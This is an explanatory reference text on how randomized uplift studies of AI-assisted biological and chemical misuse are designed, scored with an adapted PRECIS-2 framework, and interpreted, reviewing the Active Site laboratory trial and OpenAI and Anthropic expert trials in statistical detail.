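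A commenter replied that if one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, 300 million Americans include 300 such people, while 200,000 holders of biology doctorates include an average of 0.2. On those figures, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as a member of the general public for the two populations to pose equal risk. That ratio is more plausible if nearly all novices fail. The calculation also assumes that the wish to do harm is equally common in both populations, and nobody knows whether it is. Scoring a trial with PRECIS-2 against both threat models cannot settle the dispute, but it shows which threat model the results bear on.

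### Present use, practised use and the most capable user

Even when everyone agrees on the target user, a "realistic" study could be designed to measure any of three things, which can differ widely: what people achieve with the system today, what they will achieve once they have learned to use it, or what the most capable user could achieve.

| Users | Without the system | With the system | Uplift |
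|---|---|---|---|
| Target users today | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Similar users after two years of practice | 8% | 25% | 17 points |
| The most capable users | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

In this example, practised novices gain the most from the system, although the most capable users still perform best. A researcher who reports a "worst case" should say whether it means the highest performance or the largest uplift. The figure for practised users without the system is also higher than today's, because by then they will have other AI tools and better search engines. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that this creates a "boiling frog" problem. If each new study gives its comparison group the latest ordinary tools, every measured uplift can be small while both groups' absolute ability rises a great deal.

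The same interviews suggest that people often confuse present and future performance. One interviewee complained about this and wanted studies to separate the two. Another, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A third expected the same participants to perform differently if researchers repeated a study six months later. To find interviewees, Paskov and colleagues started from published uplift studies, asked researchers to recommend others, and approached 53 people. Sixteen agreed to an interview, and together they discussed 16 studies. Two members of the team independently coded each transcript for common themes.

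This expert testimony does not establish how common the mistake is. Only one person explicitly complained about confused questions, and Paskov and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 studies the complaint applies to. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, and recruiting by recommendation tends to reach people who already know one another. But the concern fits what is known about the studies. Several aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse, while the 16 as a whole mostly recruited people who were convenient to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Researchers are unlikely to find the most capable users that way.

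Hong and colleagues say their trial may not be appropriate as an estimate of worst-case risk and may underestimate what more proficient novices could do. Before assigning the groups, they gave all participants four hours of general training in AI use, which made them slightly more practised than today's untrained users. In the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a benefit. Heavier use is also not necessarily more skilled use, because two people can send a chatbot the same number of messages but differ greatly in how well they question its answers.

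No trial can observe future users. Researchers can train participants, recruit people who already use AI heavily, or repeat a study as habits change, but each approach relies on a guess about how people will learn. Studying the most capable users requires guessing who they are and what support they would have. Studying present use requires the fewest such guesses, which may be one reason researchers so often do it.

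### The nine choices restated for an uplift study

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which offers 33 guidelines for such studies, advises researchers to state the population, task, organisational context and AI system to which their findings should apply. After also deciding whether they mean present use, practised use or the most capable user, they can apply the nine PRECIS-2 domains. The table below is this reference's own adaptation of those domains, and nobody has tested whether raters using it would agree.

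| Design choice | Question for an uplift study | What earns a 1 (very explanatory) | What earns a 5 (very pragmatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are the participants to the target user? | People chosen because they can get the most from AI | Anyone who fits the threat model, including people likely to fail |
| Recruitment | How do the search for participants and their pay affect who takes part and how hard they try? | Hand-picked enthusiasts from one institution | Open recruitment wherever such people live, study or work, with rewards that make success matter to them |
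| Setting | How different is the workplace from the target user's? | A specialist site that the target user could not enter | The kind of place the threat model describes, or a safe copy of it |
| Organisation | How much equipment, training and expert help does the study add? | Equipment, materials and coaching beyond the target user's reach | Only what the target user could obtain |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How tightly do the researchers fix the AI system and the other resources? | One model version, a set way of using it and no other help | Any version, tool or other help the target user could get |
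| Flexibility (adherence) | How hard does the study press participants to use the AI system? | Required use, reminders and removal of people who stop | Participants use it as much or as little as they like |
| Follow-up | How closely do the researchers watch, and how much time do they allow? | Short sessions with frequent checks and questionnaires | As much time as the threat model allows, with records collected in the background |
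| Primary outcome | How close is the measured result to the step that would matter in an attack? | Written answers or one isolated skill | A complete, harmless version of the task |
| Primary analysis | Whose results count? | Only people who used the AI system as instructed | Everyone, in the group to which chance assigned them |

Several rows depart from the medical original. PRECIS-2 users rate an outcome by its relevance to participants, because participants in a medical trial represent the patients who stand to benefit. Participants in an uplift study have no stake in whether they can complete the task. The outcome matters to the people an attack would harm and to those deciding whether to release the system, so the adapted question is about the outcome's relevance to an attack.

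The recruitment row also changes, because every uplift study has to find stand-ins for attackers by artificial means. The adapted row covers how this affects the sample and its motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Hourly pay rewards participants for attending, whereas a large bonus for success might make them persist more like an attacker would. As Paskov and colleagues point out, such a bonus would also give the comparison group a stronger reason to cheat.

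The adapted follow-up row includes how long participants have to work, although PRECIS-2 does not treat duration in itself as a mark of pragmatism. Duration matters here because participants stop working when the study ends, whereas a patient's illness runs its course regardless. If the threat model gives the attacker a year, a two-day study leaves out most of the attacker's opportunity to learn from mistakes.

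Training can raise or lower the organisation score, depending on the research question. In a study of present use, a week of expert coaching lowers the score because most target users lack that support. In a study of practised use, the same coaching is meant to reproduce skills that people will later have, and the score should depend on how well it does so. Loudon and colleagues allow something similar when a trial moves treatment from general practices to hospitals. The hospital setting is explanatory by the standard of current care, but it will become usual if the health service adopts the change, and the designers can record it as a deliberate feature of the intervention.

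Some studies should never score 5 on every domain, because researchers need a safe laboratory and harmless tasks even if the threat model describes neither. Researchers should accept the lower score in these cases.

### The objection that nobody can observe the standard

A sceptic could argue that all this makes the word "pragmatic" meaningless, because researchers write the threat model themselves, whereas trialists can check what usual care is. A team that can afford only students could write a threat model about students and give itself a 5 for eligibility. If it later wanted its findings to apply to experts, it could rewrite the threat model.

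Usual care is less well defined than this argument implies. According to *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, it can differ between patients, practitioners, clinics and countries, and over time. Trialists who include all of this variation may struggle to say what they compared the new treatment with. *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials* found that trial protocols describe usual care inconsistently and in too little detail. Part of the medical standard is also hypothetical. Trialists using PRECIS-2 consider who would receive a new treatment if it were part of usual care, but nobody can observe that group until a health service adopts the treatment.

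An observable standard does not guarantee agreement either. In *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health*, raters scored five trials in American healthcare settings and had detailed information about each, but their intraclass correlation coefficients ranged from only 0.05 to 0.31. This suggests that a good part of the difficulty lies in applying the scale. It does little to help the case for threat models, since raters could disagree even more about an imagined attacker.

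The sceptic is right that researchers cannot survey attackers, whereas trialists who disagree about usual care can often settle the matter by surveying clinics. Past cases offer some evidence, but there are few of them, and those attackers worked without modern AI. If AI removes the need for expertise, future attackers may not resemble past ones. A pragmatic uplift study can therefore support only a conditional claim about roughly how much access to the system changes the performance of attackers with the characteristics and resources the study assumes.

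Calling a study realistic under a particular threat model is still a meaningful claim, because the threat model rules out some designs. If a team specifies a novice with no laboratory, it cannot give its design a 5 for supplying a laboratory. Researchers can also check parts of the threat model against evidence, such as what biology students know, which AI tools they use and what equipment a given budget would buy. They could still fit the threat model to the study, but they can reduce this risk by publishing the threat model before recruiting anyone, asking outside specialists to write it, and scoring the design against at least one threat model they did not choose.

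## A laboratory uplift trial scored on all nine choices

Hong and colleagues describe their randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory biology as the largest and longest of its kind. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the results came out in February 2026. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, writes in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. For comparison, he estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial, as did Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

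### What the participants did

The researchers assigned 77 people at random to the AI group and 76 to the comparison group. Everyone could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests and answers.

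Participants worked on five tasks:

- micropipetting, which is measuring out very small amounts of liquid;
- cell culture, which is keeping human cells alive and growing;
- molecular cloning, which is joining pieces of DNA;
- virus production, which in this trial meant making a harmless virus;
- RNA quantification, which is measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that finishing them all would not amount to a dangerous procedure.

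Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked. They started with micropipetting and could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. They could not begin RNA quantification until the 23rd of the 39 sessions.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before scoring. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Among other changes, they lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial, because the supplies they had provided limited what anyone could achieve. They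 made this change before seeing results by group, so they could not have chosen it to favour one side.

Random assignment produced two similar groups. The AI group averaged 5.0 out of 30 for earlier biology experience, and the comparison group averaged 4.4. The AI group had 15 people with a bachelor's or master's degree, and the comparison group had 7. Chance could easily produce this gap, which would, if anything, favour the AI group.

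### Scores against the lone novice

The scores in the table were made for this reference, using the adapted version of the nine questions. The standard is present use, as of mid-2025, by the lone novice in the earlier example, who has no laboratory and several months to spare. Another rater could easily differ by a point on several choices.

| Design choice | Score | Main reason | Participants compared with the lone novice |
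|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 4 | Beginners, mostly undergraduates | Similar, perhaps abler |
| Recruitment | 3 | Open advertising in one area, with hourly pay | Probably less determined |
| Setting | 1 | A professional laboratory at a single site | Better off |
| Organisation | 1 | Equipment, materials and testing all supplied | Better off |
| Flexibility (delivery) | 3 | Free choice among three developers' models, but no human help | Better off for AI, worse off for advice |
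| Flexibility (adherence) | 4 | No obligation to use AI | Similar during sessions |
| Follow-up | 2 | 156 hours, daily questionnaires, no study at home | Worse off |
| Primary outcome | 4 | Three practical tasks, done separately | Better off, because the work was easier |
| Primary analysis | 5 | Everyone randomized | Not applicable |

**Eligibility.** The entry rules were loose apart from the two-week limit on earlier practical experience. The researchers accepted adults who could follow written English and were free for the whole study, and excluded only people who could not complete the safety training or who refused randomization or the study's rules. Of the participants, 81 per cent were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The participants may have been more capable than the lone novice. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end of the study averaged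 about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. Reasoning was also the only characteristic in the researchers' subgroup analysis that clearly predicted success at cell culture.

**Recruitment.** The team advertised at local universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events around Boston. Advertising would lower the score under the developers' *PRECIS-2 toolkit*, but it is realistic enough by the adapted standard. The pay is less realistic. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol, which appears to have rewarded staying to the end more than succeeding at the tasks.

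**Setting and organisation** both score 1 because the lone novice has no laboratory. The participants worked in a laboratory approved for moderately hazardous biological work. The researchers supplied the materials and arranged for the DNA that participants assembled to be tested within a day. They gave no technical coaching, which is realistic but does not offset the laboratory and other support. Both groups had the same laboratory, so the comparison between them stayed fair.

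**Flexibility of delivery.** Members of the AI group could switch between models or use several at once. They also received new models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. This freedom is realistic, but it means nobody can attribute the result to a particular model. OpenAI's models produced about 42 per cent of the text, Google's 33 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent.

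Other rules were much tighter. The researchers blocked email, messaging and other developers' AI models, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. Outside the trial, a lone novice could ask a stranger for advice. That novice might also get refusals from the public version of a model that participants did not get, because the trial's models ran without classifiers. The trial scores 3 because of this mixture.

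**Flexibility of adherence.** Nobody had to use AI, and individual use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The researchers tracked attendance closely and counted participants as adherent if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks early. Loudon and colleagues give a similar rule as an example of explanatory design, in which researchers withdraw patients who take less than 90 per cent of their medication. The attendance threshold in this trial was also about 90 per cent, but the researchers used it to define a secondary analysis. The score is 4 because the AI group could use the models only during sessions and on the study's own devices.

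**Follow-up.** The sessions gave each participant up to 156 hours. The rules forbade research or practice on the tasks at home, whereas a determined attacker would presumably read in the evenings. Software continuously recorded AI use, searches and screen time, which is fairly unobtrusive, but participants also filled in a daily workload questionnaire, and safety officers were always present. Measurement can lower this score even in a very pragmatic trial. The toolkit's worked example, a British trial of ibuprofen, paracetamol and steam for respiratory infections, scores 5 on seven of the nine choices but only 2 for follow-up, because the researchers telephoned patients about their symptom diaries.

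**Primary outcome.** Completing three practical tasks is far closer to a real attack than answering written questions. But participants did not carry the product of one task into the next, and the researchers simplified some of the work, especially the cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, adds that specialists generally consider the harmless virus simpler to build than influenza. A stricter rater could reasonably give the outcome a 3.

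**Primary analysis.** The trial clearly scores 5 here because its main analysis included all 153 people in their randomly assigned groups and counted anyone who left before finishing the core tasks as not having finished.

On the wheel, the trial would score near the rim for eligibility, adherence, outcome and analysis, but at the hub for setting and organisation. Calling it pragmatic or explanatory would hide this difference. It measured what beginners could do when they used AI as much as they chose, in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. Compared with the lone novice in the threat model, participants had the advantages of the laboratory and unfiltered models, but the time limit, isolation and modest incentive held them back. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the trial overstates or understates the uplift for a lone novice.

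### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the comparison group. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the comparison group's) was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the comparison group's or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

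| Task | AI group | Comparison group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who kept to the protocol, the gap was wider, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant (P = 0.025).

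The result for cell culture is only suggestive. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect on any of four tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Analysing only the people who kept to the protocol also weakens the protection of randomization. Each group had 64 such people, but those who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

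The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. This result is not fully independent of the success rate, because the calculation counts people who never succeeded as still waiting when the trial ended. A higher success rate therefore shortens the average wait even if the successful participants are no faster. Those who succeeded with AI typically needed three attempts, versus four in the comparison group.

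Because so few people finished some of the tasks, the researchers also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks, all but micropipetting, into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is the best sign of a benefit in the trial, but 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Nobody reaches the fourth step of a task without passing the third, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead.

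The researchers had also preregistered one intermediate milestone for each task. In RNA quantification, 18 per cent of the AI group reached it, compared with 9 per cent of the comparison group. In virus production, 13 per cent of each group did. The AI group was somewhat ahead in cell culture and cloning. Again, none of the differences was significant.

### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and in task difficulty. It also assumes the effects of AI on the different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses results from the other tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86 per cent.

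The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it draws on the individual tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. Borrowing information across tasks is reasonable when only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few had finished, and it assumes that AI has broadly similar effects across tasks. If AI helps with routine laboratory work but not with designing DNA, an estimate for the typical task won't describe its effect on either very well.

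Some evidence supports such a split. The percentages for virus production correspond to 14 people in the AI group and 9 in the comparison group. Only 4 of the 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9. Most of the others must have failed at cloning, since they could not have attempted virus production without succeeding at cell culture. Conversation records show that participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested cloning materials sooner than the comparison group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. With numbers this small, luck could account for much of the difference.

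### Why the trial could have missed a moderate effect

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the comparison group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have 90 per cent power, meaning a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were about 6 per cent in both groups.

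The assumptions came from simulations based on pilot work, and the error lay in two of the three tasks.

| Core task | Assumed, comparison group | Observed, comparison group | Assumed, AI group | Observed, AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

Hong and colleagues planned for a 53 per cent success rate at cell culture without AI, which was almost exactly right. They write that the rate was much higher than they anticipated, which may be true of their general expectations. They misjudged the cloning task most. They suggest that future trials use larger pilots to estimate these rates, or give participants more time.

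With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled novices' odds of success, raising completion from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

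Active Site says that to test whether AI would help, it deliberately made conditions very hard for novices. This makes sense in an explanatory trial, because a task that most people can do without AI leaves little room for improvement. But a task that hardly anyone can do even with AI is just as uninformative, and the core tasks turned out to be close to that. Cell culture, at which more than half of each group succeeded, gave a much more precise estimate.

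Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12 per cent of the comparison group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over, so these forecasts did not affect the choice of sample size.

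The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so these results don't show that knowledge of virology makes people worse at predicting such trials. Still, people who knew the work well seem to have underestimated how hard beginners would find it.

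The survey also asked about the chance of a large disease outbreak in 2028 caused by people, by accident or on purpose. "Large" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When the institute asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the comparison group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters evidently thought the trial was relevant to real risk, but a hypothetical fivefold difference in the laboratory only roughly doubled their original estimate.

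They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems have tended to improve faster on benchmarks than forecasters expect, so these figures could be too low.

### How participants used AI

Members of the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day. They ran fewer internet searches than the comparison group and used AI more than any single website. But when the researchers asked at the end which resources had helped, both groups named YouTube more often than any one AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn some physical skills better from a demonstration than from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging whether they look healthy.

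Forty per cent of the AI group uploaded no images to OpenAI's or Google's systems. The records from Anthropic's Claude did not include uploaded files, so the share who never uploaded an image at all could be somewhat lower. A photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have let the model give much more specific advice, so many participants may have missed out on a useful ability.

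Heavier AI use did not clearly predict success at cell culture. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploaded images, the ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52). The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings better results, but the trial did not randomize how much each person used AI. Participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from the answers.

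Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the comparison group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

Contamination seems to have been rare. In the comparison group, four people said they had used AI for the study, two of them once and two occasionally. Another 65 said they never had, and 7 gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion. These figures are self-reported, and the study's records would not show whether someone had consulted a chatbot at home, but the network blocks must have made it difficult to use one during sessions.

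### The limits the authors set

Hong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results for individual tasks, because participants chose how to divide their time, the tasks opened on different dates, and some depended on others. Randomization still makes the overall comparison on each task fair, but it cannot show how AI produced a difference. About 53 people in the AI group and 42 in the comparison group succeeded at cell culture and so could attempt virus production. Of these, 14 in the AI group (26 per cent) and 9 in the comparison group (21 per cent) succeeded. Much of the AI group's lead in virus production therefore came from more of its members reaching that task, and the trial gives little reason to think AI helped greatly with the task itself.

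Their warning against treating the result as a worst-case estimate applies to the tools as well as the users. Participants had ordinary chatbots, and the same models might have helped more with added software, such as easier interfaces or links to tools that automate laboratory work. Since the trial, specialised biology systems have appeared that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, where the trial's models often failed.

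Righetti, in his post for METR, likewise thinks the trial may understate what AI can do in practice, because it measures a model's ability and the participants' skill together, and outside developers can take months to build good tools for a new model. But he believes the trial shows that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He also stresses that the trial directly tested only one threat model, a novice attempting laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. A trial of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

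## Who takes part and how they are recruited

Eligibility and recruitment strongly affect the result of an uplift study, because what people get from an AI system depends on what they already know. A beginner may learn things from it that an expert already knows, but may also act on mistakes that an expert would spot. Two studies of the same model can therefore both be right and still find very different uplifts if their participants differ in expertise.

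### What narrow selection buys and costs

Participants with similar backgrounds tend to have similar scores, which makes a difference caused by AI easier to see. A common approximation for the number of people a study needs is

people per group ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group, and d is the smallest uplift the researchers want to detect. The 16 gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suppose they want to detect an uplift of 1 point on a 10-point scale. If they accept anyone who has studied some biology and the standard deviation is 2.5 points, they need 100 people in each group. If they accept only final-year students from similar courses and the standard deviation falls to 1.25, they need 25.

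Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues select participants more carefully to reduce variation or prevent dropout, and accept a smaller or less representative sample. Selecting people who are likely to get a lot out of AI can also increase the uplift itself. This is the explanatory approach to eligibility, and it suits a study of whether a model can help anyone at all.

The drawback is that the result applies only to people like the participants. A small sample is also unlikely to include anyone exceptionally able, and a single attacker of that kind might be the main concern. Twelve people drawn at random have only an 11 per cent chance of including someone from the most able 1 per cent of their population.

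Researchers can reduce the effect of variation without excluding anyone by sorting participants by experience and randomizing within each level. They can also use a crossover design, in which each person does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half the participants start with AI. In the first example above, if the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.6, a crossover with about 40 people can give the same precision as the original design with 200. This makes the design useful for studying experts, who are scarce and differ greatly from one another. But people who start with AI still know what it taught them when they do the second task without it, which may make the measured uplift too small.

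### Why broad eligibility is not always pragmatic

Broad eligibility criteria reduced the effect in the MyTEMP dialysis trial, but the smaller effect was the right one to measure for a policy covering every patient. The same reasoning doesn't justify recruiting a cross-section of the public for an uplift study, because few threat models concern the average adult.

CB-1 is Anthropic's threat model for known chemical and biological weapons. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and safeguards, describes CB-1's target user as an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Broad entry rules can hide uplift in this group, which is the effect the developer wants to know about. Suppose 10 per cent of a study's participants fit that description, and AI raises their success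 rate by 20 percentage points but does nothing for the others. The average uplift would be 2 points, which the study would probably fail to detect.

Researchers should therefore use the threat model to decide which population to study, and recruit broadly within that population. A study of science graduates should exclude most of the public, but it should not exclude graduates who seem disorganized or unlikely to succeed.

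Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they use students, professionals and subject specialists in place of attackers. Even when these participants have the right skills, their motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of attackers. Outside misuse research, one interviewee who studied the use of AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Another suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well its tasks represent the real ones and what they would conclude from different results. Researchers could ask the same questions about their participants.

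### Students and experts in OpenAI's 2024 study

For a study published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomized the biologists and students separately. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and specialists who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

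Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. With 25 people in each group, the study could have detected only very large effects.

Experts appear to gain more from AI than students do, but the two groups in the study used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered sensitive questions directly, and the students had the standard version. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1 per cent of the experts'. The study cannot show how much of the difference in gains came from expertise and how much from the model.

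The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI avoided strong conclusions about students in general. These participants may have been reasonable stand-ins for people with some training, but they did not represent typical undergraduates well.

For security reasons, every participant in OpenAI's study had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude some of the people a threat model might describe. OpenAI also kept the sample small because each repetition of the study exposes more people to sensitive information. Adding participants makes the result more precise but slightly increases the risk that the study is meant to assess.

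### Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic has run several trials that ask PhD-level biologists to write a detailed plan for a difficult virology procedure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic reports that participants with the model scored 0.668 on average, which was 1.97 times the average of the internet-only group. Anthropic had decided before the trial that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably make the plan unworkable by itself. Participants with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures.

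The uplift was just below the threshold, and the groups were small. According to Anthropic's later card for Mythos Preview, 10 people had Opus 4.5 and 11 had only the internet. If one of the 10 had scored 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, the ratio would have reached the threshold. Biologists with doctorates differ by more than that, so luck in recruitment or assignment could easily have decided whether the result reached the threshold.

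For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a similar trial in which 12 people used the model, 10 used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 used only the internet. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete plan, but with so few participants this is limited reassurance. If 22 per cent of such biologists could succeed with the model, a sample of 12 would still contain no successes about 5 per cent of the time.

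These participants fit one of Anthropic's threat models much better than another. An earlier version of its safety policy addressed the risk that a model might bring a team of people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a state weapons programme. The trial would score 4 for eligibility under that threat model. It would score 1 or 2 under CB-1, in which the target user has an undergraduate degree, because the participants are much better trained. A large uplift among them would not show that science graduates could benefit as much.

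Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times with extra tools and no human participant. These plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the plans people wrote with the model's help. Five attempts are too few to establish a difference, but the result raises doubts about how much the biologists' training contributed. If a model can do a written task alone, recruiting experts may add little, though laboratory work still depends on the skill of the person doing it.

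### Chemists, teams and generalists in later trials

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a trial in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. In another exercise, five teams of three worked on a biological misuse scenario, and every team's plan had critical gaps. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a practised AI user. Such a team resembles a funded group much more than a lone biologist does.

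The table shows how small the samples get as participants become more specialised. The "novices" in the last row are the participants in Active Site's laboratory trial.

| Trial | Participants | With AI | Without AI | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | PhD chemists | 7 | 3 | Written |
| Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | 12 | 6 | Written |
| Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | 10 | 11 | Written |
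| OpenAI, 2024 | PhD biologists | 25 | 25 | Written |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Students | 25 | 25 | Written |
| Active Site | Novices | 77 | 76 | Laboratory |

The word "expert" also means different things in different trials. OpenAI used it for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, while Anthropic sometimes calls participants with doctorates non-experts because they have no background in weapons or biodefence. Comparisons of "expert uplift" across trials may therefore involve quite different people, so researchers should describe participants' training instead of relying on the label.

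Anthropic has also compared specialists with generalists on a beneficial task, planning how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. For Mythos 5, it paired six biologists with experts in using AI, forming three teams with a specialist in plant disease and three with a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

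Six teams are too few to give much confidence in that conclusion. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team also had the model, so the exercise does not show how large the gap would have been without it. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The two exercises suggest that specialist knowledge gives people with AI at most a modest advantage on a short planning task.

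### Do trials of novices give a late warning?

The argument that novice trials give a late warning, because experts would benefit from a better model first, depends on four premises:

- people with expertise can make dangerous use of a model before novices can;
- some of those people might actually do so;
- the delay before novices catch up is long enough to matter;
- decision-makers will wait for novices to succeed before they act.

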